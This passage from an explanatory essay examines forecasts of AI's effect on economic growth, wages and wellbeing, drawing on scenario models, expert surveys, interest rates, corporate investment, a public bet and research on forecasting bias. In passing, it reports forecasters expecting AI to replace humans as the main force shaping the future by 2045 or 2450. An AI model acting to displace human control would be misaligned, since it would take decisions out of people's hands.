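Now suppose a free pill lets everyone live in good health to 88, and they still retire at 65. GDP per person, the usual measure of how rich a country is, eventually falls 9 percent, to $150,000 × 45 ÷ 88, or about $77,000. Yet almost everyone would take the pill. If AI speeds up medicine more than industry, GDP will be a poor measure of its benefits.

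GDP can also overstate improvements in people's lives. If AI made fraud easier and households paid for protection against it, their spending would raise GDP even though they would be no safer than before.

The economist Diane Coyle (2026) writes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* that most economic studies of AI concern how far it could raise productivity, and few address what the higher productivity would be for. In her view, growth comes from solving problems that people still have and will pay to solve. Once a technology has solved a problem, the solution becomes cheap and stops driving growth. In the mid-19th century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity is now essential, yet generating it accounts for only about 2 percent of British GDP. Coyle expects AI to become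 just as essential and just as cheap, while people spend more on things that depend on trust and human relationships.

Light shows that a technology can improve life enormously while its share of the economy stays small. Coyle's argument is therefore stronger against forecasts of permanently fast GDP growth than against the hope that AI will improve people's lives. But it does identify a way the fifth premise could fail, because an old person who needs help getting dressed gains little from an economy that grows by making software and entertainment cheaper.

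### Three scenarios for 2030

Even if AI produces what people need, they have to be able to afford it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates how the gains might be divided between workers and owners of capital up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the study. Anthropic sells AI and benefits if investors expect AI to have large effects, though the prospect of mass unemployment is bad publicity. Some of the simulation's starting values come from Anthropic's data on how people use its AI.

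In the model, about 62 percent of workers have cognitive jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. The rest do jobs such as building, cooking and driving, which AI does not directly affect. AI takes over some cognitive tasks and helps people with others. Displaced workers look for new jobs, which takes longer if they have to change occupation. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so slow progress on some tasks holds back total output.

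The size of the gain depends mainly on four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI can do × share of those done with AI × gain per task

In the extreme scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 percent. The 0.8 is a natural logarithm and means that AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects. GDP rises by more than 14 percent because investors also add capital. The table shows the results at the start of 2030.

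| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
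| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The typical answers lead to nearly the same results as the substantial scenario.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of AI's contribution so far. In the model, AI can help with 14 percent of tasks as of mid-2026, people use it for a tenth of those, and it raises productivity on them by 35 to 57 percent. These assumptions imply a total gain of about 0.3 percent since AI arrived, whereas labour productivity grew by 2.4 percent in the past year alone. So even on the assumptions of economists at an AI company, most of the recent growth had other causes, although they describe their estimate of how many tasks AI affects as conservative.

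The model has no robots that could take over physical work, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out recessions caused by laid-off workers spending less, financial crises, catastrophes and political reactions. It assumes that a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. These simplifications make the scenarios look less disruptive than the real changes might be. The model also mostly ignores how automated research could lead to further automation, so it could understate growth.

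### What happens to wages

The extreme scenario combines growth of 15 percent a year with almost no benefit to workers as a group. Let output without AI be 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. With AI, output is 132 and the labour share is 45 percent:

total wages = 0.45 × 132 ≈ 60

Total wages would be the same as without AI, and owners of capital would receive the entire gain of 32. Wages would still be higher than in 2026, since they would have grown without AI too. But cognitive workers as a group would earn 31 percent less than without AI, because of lower pay and fewer jobs, and other workers would gain nearly the same amount.

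Savings would protect some people. The return on capital would rise from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, so existing investments would earn about 28 percent more. An office worker who kept their job but took an 11.5 percent pay cut would break even only if about 29 percent of their household's income already came from investments.

The result that total wages stay the same is partly a coincidence. It depends on how easily the economy can add capital, such as computers and power stations. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and workers receive less. Korinek and colleagues also report results for other assumptions, and multiplying GDP by the labour share in each case gives:

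| How easily capital expands | GDP compared with no AI | Labour share | Total wages compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity of 1) | +21% | 41% | −17% |
| Fairly easily (elasticity of 3, the main case) | +32% | 45% | about the same |
| Without limit | +43% | 49% | +17% |

In the long run, the last row is the most likely outcome under standard theory, because investors keep building machines until the return falls back to normal, and workers receive the gain. This holds only if some essential work still needs people. The 34 percent rise in pay for builders and cooks comes from their scarcity, which would end if robots could do their jobs. Pascual Restrepo's model, in which the labour share falls towards zero, describes that later stage. Wages could still rise as the labour share falls. If output rose tenfold and workers received only 10 percent of it, total wages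 would be about two-thirds higher than today, when workers receive 60 percent.

Governments could also redistribute the gains. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. Korinek and colleagues note that no country has ever made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology. When imports from China destroyed American factory jobs, the people who benefited mostly did not compensate those who were hurt.

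Recent data offer some support for this concern. American workers' real hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than a third as fast as productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labour share, which is narrower than the model's, fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since its records began in 1947. One year is a short time, and AI is unlikely to be the main cause because its contribution so far has been small. Still, pay is not automatically keeping up with faster productivity growth. AI's direct benefits are also uneven. Jeffrey Jones (2026) of Gallup reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that employees who use AI are more likely to have good jobs already.

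### Would abundance take away people's purpose?

Even if everyone did receive a generous share, many people might find it hard to fill their time. Keynes dreaded the age of leisure for this reason. He thought evolution had shaped people for the struggle to survive, and that those with no special talents would have trouble occupying themselves. In his opinion, most of the idle rich of his own day had failed to do so.

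The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the worry further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). In what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work, but people can still raise children, keep fit and learn languages. In deep redundancy, machines make those efforts unnecessary as well. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to study if a device can put the knowledge into their brain, and a robot might be better at bringing up a child. People would then have almost no practical reason to do anything.

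Bostrom is fairly hopeful. People can experience pleasure and beauty without being useful, and they can adopt goals that no machine can achieve for them. A marathon runner wants to run the distance, even though a taxi would be faster. Millions of people still play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Other people can also give someone a purpose, as when a friend wants a visit from that person in particular.

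Retirement provides some evidence against Keynes's fear that ordinary people cannot cope with free time. Crafts finds that leisure contributes to the high life satisfaction of retired people, although most of them are not needed at work and many have no special talents. But retired people have usually chosen to stop working, have friends in the same position and can feel they have earned their rest. Unemployed people have just as much free time and tend to be much less satisfied. They have less money, and others often think less of them.

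How the free time arrives therefore matters as much as the amount. In the extreme scenario for 2030, it would arrive as unemployment for almost one worker in eight. Keynes suggested sharing out whatever work remained. If employers did that well enough to keep unemployment at its normal rate, a 40-hour week would shrink by a little over three hours. Sharing the work would be difficult because many of the remaining jobs would be in building, care and repair, while most of the people looking for work would have spent their careers in offices.

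## What economists, AI developers and investors expect

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects predictions for 2025 to 2035, in which most economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and most AI insiders expect it to add 3 to 30. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, the lowest forecast would raise income per person from $87,000 to about $107,000 in ten years, and the highest would raise it to $1.4 million. The two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026).

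### Forecasts for the next ten years

Low forecasts come from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the bank Goldman Sachs. But the forecast from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is above the usual range, as is the most optimistic projection by Baily and colleagues. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach 18 percent in a scenario where machines learn to do all human work within 20 years.

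| Forecast | Added growth per year, as Cunningham lists it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | US total factor productivity (TFP) |
| IMF | 0.2 | European productivity over five years |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | US TFP |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity in countries such as the US and UK |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US labour productivity once most firms use AI |
| BIS | 2.5 | GDP |
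| Baily and colleagues | 2.8 | Output |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Output with full automation |
| Epoch AI's GATE | 30 | World output |

The figures in the table measure different things. The OECD's 2024 forecast of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth, which also includes the gains from giving workers more equipment. The BIS assumed 1.5 points of extra productivity growth, and the 2.5 in the table seems to reflect the larger effect on GDP. For GATE and Korinek and Suh, the table gives total growth, not just the part that AI adds.

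Many of the forecasts also depend on one another. The IMF used Acemoglu's method, and the BIS took its assumption from Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

AI developers mostly give higher figures than economists. Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei thinks AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Both men are describing possibilities, so comparing their figures with economists' central estimates exaggerates the gap. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings in a decade would require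 only about 15 percent a year.

Some insiders expect much less. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, as saying he does not personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years, although the model gives that result with some reasonable settings. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September 2026 that AI could raise labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points, according to Zhao (2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. McCrory based this estimate on current models and how they are used now, so it excludes any gains from better models.

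Some economists forecast growth above the usual range for their profession. Moll and Imas have a baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year. Gad Levanon expects total growth of 3 to 4 percent through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

### Asking everyone the same questions

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave everyone the same survey, which avoided the problem of mixed measures. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published their study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 in the AI industry and 25 in policy research), 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the American public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and the survey took about eight hours on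 average.

Only two participants came from the pool of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, and most had never published in one of the top five journals. The Forecasting Research Institute, which led the study, is therefore generous in calling them "leading economists" in its summary. About 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey.

Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, but it did not have to be widely used.

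| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving anywhere people can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical work better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% | 13% | 18% |

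By mid-2026, AI was already close to the slow scenario in software, completing 12-hour tasks about half the time in METR's tests. The probabilities may therefore be out of date. Respondents to a related survey in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

The next table shows the median forecasts of growth in total US GDP, which also rises with population. The 2030 forecasts are averages for 2025–2029, and the 2050 forecasts are averages for 2045–2049.

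| | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 80 percent range for 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Growth of 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison. Those eight range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. For the late 2040s, the two available official forecasts are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Economists therefore seem to expect AI to offset some of the slowdown that an ageing population would otherwise cause.

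The median forecast in every group, including the AI experts, is well below explosive growth, even if AI surpasses people at most work by 2030. The highest figures from well-known insiders are therefore not typical of people working in the field, though some of the experts forecast growth well above 10 percent.

Economists expect ordinary households to gain much less than the economy as a whole. If AI progresses rapidly, GDP would more than double by 2050, while median household income, after inflation, would rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000, or about 0.8 percent a year. AI experts expect faster growth but a lower median income, $95,000. Economists also expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62 to 55 percent, and average life satisfaction to be slightly lower than today.

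### Disagreement about AI or about economics?

Economists and AI experts agree more about how fast AI will progress than about how it will affect economic growth. Economists put the combined probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent and AI experts put it at 62 percent, but their growth forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress differ by almost two percentage points. People within each group disagree with one another even more than the two groups do.

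Karger and colleagues broke down the total spread in economists' forecasts for 2030 by source. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 percent from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. By contrast, Cunningham had concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress.

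The 0.3 percent does not mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability below 7 percent, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. This barely affects their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point. Suppose one economist thinks rapid progress has a 7 percent chance and another 20 percent:

difference in expected growth = (0.20 − 0.07) × 1 point = 0.13 points

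If both thought rapid progress would add 28 points, the same disagreement about AI would separate their forecasts by 3.6 points. Cunningham's explanation could therefore be right for people who expect powerful AI to cause explosive growth, even though it is wrong for most economists. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those is more likely as disagreement about economics.

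Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have imagined different things when they read the rapid scenario, and that seeing past growth rates in the survey may have drawn their answers towards the historical average. Still, the economists forecast only 3.5 percent growth when told to assume rapid progress, so doubts about whether AI will improve cannot be the main reason for their caution.

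### What interest rates suggest

Investors have more to lose from a wrong forecast than survey respondents do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 15 years has little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow. If many people think this way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the few savers. The same happens if people expect AI to kill them, since savings are no use to the dead. In the simplest version of the theory:

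real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth in income per person

When Chow and colleagues wrote, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen since. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In November, long-term real yields reached their highest level in more than two decades. Chinn (2026) shows in *Is It Real?* that higher expected inflation explains little of the increase between February and September.

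The 2026 rise in interest rates is what one would expect if investors were starting to believe in fast growth, but there are other possible explanations. The economist Tom Lawler compared three models in which much of the rise comes from expectations of higher short-term rates. Investors might expect higher short-term rates because they think the economy will grow faster, or because they think the Federal Reserve will try to hold down inflation. Borrowing to build data centres also pushes rates up, whether or not the data centres prove useful.

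A modest chance of explosive growth would be hard to detect in bond yields. Suppose impatience adds 1 percentage point to the ten-year real yield and normal income growth of 2 percent a year adds another 2, for a yield of about 3 percent. If investors were certain that growth would jump to 15 percent after five years, the yield would be about 9 percent. If they saw a 20 percent chance of that jump, it would be only about 3.9 percent. Today's yield is therefore hard to reconcile with investors confidently expecting explosive growth by the early 2030s, but it does not rule out their seeing a modest chance of it. In the 2010s, real yields were often below 1 percent while income grew at its usual rate, so other forces can easily hide a difference of one point.

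Economists also dispute whether faster growth must raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the objection that the effect depends on the kind of growth. More of the same goods would make extra money less valuable in future, but people would have a reason to save for a new treatment that added 20 healthy years to life.

Interest rates also depend on how the gains are distributed. A worker who expects AI to take their job has good reason to save more, even if the economy is about to boom. In a model by Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution describes in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by contrast, people compete to build up wealth because it will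 determine how much AI labour they control, and this competition pushes rates up well before any breakthrough.

Bond prices around the release of new AI models give mixed evidence of what investors expect. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites an earlier study that found US yields fell around releases of mostly proprietary models, but finds that yields rise after the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify. A simple rule that better AI raises interest rates does not fit both results. Investors may expect the two kinds of AI to have different economic effects.

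### What companies' spending implies

Investment in AI is a more direct test of expectations, because companies would not spend so much unless they expected a return. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) examines Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Their combined investment is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027.

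To infer the productivity gain companies expect from their spending, Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the companies' equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion they spent in 2022 just replaced it. The companies therefore owned $620 billion of equipment that year (155 ÷ 0.25). Their spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, enough to replace what wears out and expand that stock to about 2.7 times its original size. Because companies in the model want equipment in proportion to productivity, the spending is justified only if productivity in the AI sector also rises about 2.7-fold.

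The AI sector was only about 3 percent of the economy before the boom, so this adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 2.6 points |
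| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 6.8 points |

Only the first row follows from the investment figures. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chance to represent maximum uncertainty, so the other two rows do not show what companies expect. The spending implies about 0.8 percentage points of extra annual growth, near the middle of the economists' range in Cunningham's collection.

Some insiders expect faster growth than in the singularity scenario. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably be twice its current size in five or six years, which would require growth of 12 to 15 percent a year. Wachter and Wachter also estimate that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would add $52 trillion of output a year, well above current US output, if it were equivalent to 300 million extra office workers producing $175,000 each.

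Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer what investors expect after 2030. Investors in the 500 largest US companies receive dividends of about 1 percent a year. If they require a real return of 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by 7 percent a year. This estimate is fragile because nobody can observe the return investors require. If they required 6 percent, the same share prices would imply growth of only 5 percent.

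Companies can also be wrong, as they were in the late 1990s when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Each of the five companies may be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. Wachter and Wachter accept that either mistake would make their estimate too high. Excessive caution among managers would make it too low.

Their results also weaken the interest-rate test. With moderately cautious investors, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, even in the singularity scenario. Growth in the model comes in rare, unpredictable jumps, which makes people want safe savings. A small rise in interest rates could therefore fit a wide range of beliefs about AI.

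### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, five people bet on whether US GDP per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. At today's level, that would be a rise from $87,000 to about $100,000. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which rules out a recovery from a recession. The 15 percent threshold is roughly the growth rate in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

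According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each. Benjamin Moll bet $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho bet $200,000 against it. EconoTimes later gave Moll's stake as $80,000 and reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was betting on fast growth and the economist Robin Hanson against it.

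The original stakes are $240,000 against $60,000, or odds of 4:1. At a probability of 20 percent, neither side would expect to gain:

0.2 × $240,000 = 0.8 × $60,000 = $48,000

If both sides care only about the money, MacAskill's side must think the chance is above 20 percent and Moll's side must think it is below. The odds do not show what investors in general think, because only five people arranged the bet, on social media, and some may have joined partly to draw attention to their views.

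Fast growth may also make the money worth less to the winners. In an economy growing by 15 percent a year, MacAskill might already be much richer and have less use for his winnings. The bet would then appeal to him on financial grounds alone only if he thought his chance of winning was well above 20 percent.

The bet also does not test whether AI will end stagnation. Moll's side would win even if income per person grew by 10 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, nearly doubling.

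## How optimism and prior beliefs shape the forecasts

People often call a forecast of very fast growth optimistic, but the word covers three beliefs, any one of which a person can hold without the other two. Capability optimism is the belief that AI will soon be able to do most human work. Growth optimism is the belief that AI will make output rise much faster. Outcome optimism is the belief that people will be better off as a result.

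### Three kinds of optimism

Moll and Imas are optimistic about AI's capabilities and call themselves "extremely bullish on AI", yet Moll has bet money against 15 percent growth. This combination is common. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median employee of an AI company expects large advances in AI by 2030 and growth of 2.5 percent a year, the same as the median economist.

Forecasters can be optimistic about growth without assuming much further progress in AI. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimate what would happen if AI spread as earlier technologies did. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year in Europe when electricity spread, and from 1.4 to 2.2 percent in the United States with computers and the internet. They therefore expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade. In France, where they put potential productivity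 growth at 0.5 percent, this would more than double the rate, and it would depend more on wide use of AI than on further breakthroughs.

Diane Coyle's view comes closest to outcome optimism on its own. She expects AI to become as essential and as cheap as electricity, which would help households but add little to growth. Others expect AI to be extremely powerful and dread it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best known of them, thinks hopeful and fearful experts differ largely in mood. *Making AI Inevitable* recounts that he attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

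The case for AI as a cure for stagnation and scarcity depends on AI becoming very capable, that capability producing fast growth, and the growth leading to a good outcome. If someone gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps happen, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

Liking a technology can make people more optimistic about several separate questions at once. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of the risks, even though they had read nothing about risks.

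### One formula, two answers

Even economists who use the same method can reach very different forecasts. Acemoglu multiplies four inputs, much as Korinek and colleagues did for their 2030 scenarios. Grouped in pairs, the inputs give:

TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP that AI affects × average cost saving

The first two inputs in the table below make up the share of GDP, and the last two make up the saving. Acemoglu multiplies 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent and gets a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel use the same formula but multiply 30 percent by 22.8 percent, which gives 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year.

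MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both groups of inputs. The last column of the table starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and shows how that figure changes as his inputs are replaced one after another, from the top down.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can help with | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
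| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The two forecasts differ most in their estimates of how much work AI can help with. Acemoglu's estimate of 20 percent matches a study that examined jobs task by task. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study based on the abilities that jobs require, which gives about 60 percent for the United States. That study does not measure shares of GDP, so they have to assume that its figure is similar to the GDP share.

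Acemoglu's figure for profitability comes from research on computer vision, which found that AI would save firms money on 23 percent of suitable tasks at current prices. Aghion and Bunel object that he assumes prices will not fall for ten years. AI becomes profitable for about half of the tasks within a decade if computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, and for about 80 percent if they fall by 50 percent a year.

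The two sides also disagree about which experiments to count. Acemoglu leaves out a study in which programmers became 56 percent more productive, because he thinks its task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel include it, which helps raise the average saving from 27 to 40 percent.

Aghion and Bunel are more convincing about prices because computing has kept getting cheaper. Acemoglu's exposure figure is based more firmly on actual tasks, but it reflects what AI could do in about 2023. AI can do much more now, so his total is probably too low. It is also at the bottom of the range of 0.07 to 1.24 points that Aghion and Bunel derive from published studies. Arnon assumes that AI could affect 40 percent of GDP and estimates a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, which falls between the other two estimates.

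Small leanings compound in a formula that multiplies its inputs. An economist who sets each of the four inputs 50% higher gets an answer about five times as large (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1), even though each choice may seem reasonable on its own.

Choosing the formula is also a judgement, and it may matter more than the inputs. If firms could profitably use AI for every task in the economy, Aghion and Bunel's figures for savings (0.4) and labour's share (0.57) would multiply to a gain of 23 percent over ten years, or about 2.1 percent a year. The formula cannot produce explosive growth from savings of that size, because it leaves out machines that build more machines and AI that speeds up research. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that leaving out the automation of research may make their estimate too low.

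### Why arguments change few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament to test whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other subjects. Among other things, they estimated how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. They shared their reasoning in teams and could win prizes for good explanations. They also earned rewards for predicting what the other group would say, which gave them a reason to understand its arguments.

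According to Asterisk, the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent over four months of discussion, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent. The gap between the two groups grew from fivefold to tenfold.

The experts' 25 percent is fragile. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that it is the median of only five AI specialists. When 23 specialists answered the same question in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5 percent. Yet in that survey the specialists gave a 15 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year of growth above 15 percent. An event cannot be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so the wording of the question must have strongly affected the answers.

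Participants may have failed to agree because they had dozens of questions to answer and too little time for each. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They discussed the risk of an AI catastrophe rather than economic growth.

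The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and both groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well. Even so, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

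Both the worried participants and the sceptics thought there was about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental side of nearly all economically relevant work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

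Matt Clancy, who wrote the Asterisk essay, thinks such debates fail because the arguments are weak evidence. In his 2023 debate with Besiroglu, he put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent and Besiroglu put it at 65 percent. Both assumed AI that could do most or all human work, so they were not disagreeing about capability.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, shows what weak evidence does to such a disagreement:

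new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a new growth model has a strength of 2. Someone who initially gives the claim a 15 percent chance has odds of 15 to 85, which double to 30 to 85, or 26 percent. Someone who starts at 65 percent moves to 79 percent. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 50 to 53 points. Raising the sceptic's estimate from 15 to 65 percent would take evidence with a strength of about 10.

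Clancy doubts that economic models can be very persuasive. For instance, Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so readers mostly have to decide which assumptions they already believe. He thinks those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. He admits that his explanation is circular if a weak argument just means one that fails to persuade.

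Weak evidence explains why people changed their forecasts so little, but not why the superforecasters' forecasts moved away from the experts'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where events would not soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried others were.

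Judging by Hadshar's figures, conformity may also have played a part. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers about when advanced AI would arrive shrank by 38 percent, while the spread among nine AI specialists grew by 35 percent. The superforecasters' answers did not move closer to the specialists' answers.

### Wishful thinking

Desirability bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. Psychologists have tested it since the 1950s with packs of cards. They tell people what fraction of the cards are marked and ask them to guess whether the next card is marked. People say yes more often if a marked card would win them money than if it would lose them money.

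In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely. They found a clear bias in yes-or-no guesses about cards but little evidence of one when people gave probabilities. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) also had trouble finding the bias in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*. If the same holds for AI, hope may influence people more when they declare that AI will end poverty than when they have to give a probability.

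Other studies find a stronger effect. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked American football fans to predict the winner of a game. Supporters picked their own team much more often than neutral fans did, even when a correct answer was worth $50. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, ruled out differences in knowledge as the explanation for this kind of gap. He showed people price charts and decided at random who would profit from a high price and who from a low one. Those who would profit from a high price predicted higher prices.

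These experiments show that wishful thinking exists, but not how much it affects forecasts of what a technology will do over decades. Evidence about AI is vaguer than the odds in a pack of cards, and forecasters may wait years to learn whether they were right. Both make hopeful forecasts easier to believe, so the bias could be larger than in the experiments.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that futurists wishfully expect a wonderful technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and compared the dates with the predictors' life expectancy. They found that the predictions did not tend to cluster just before the predictors' expected deaths. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made.

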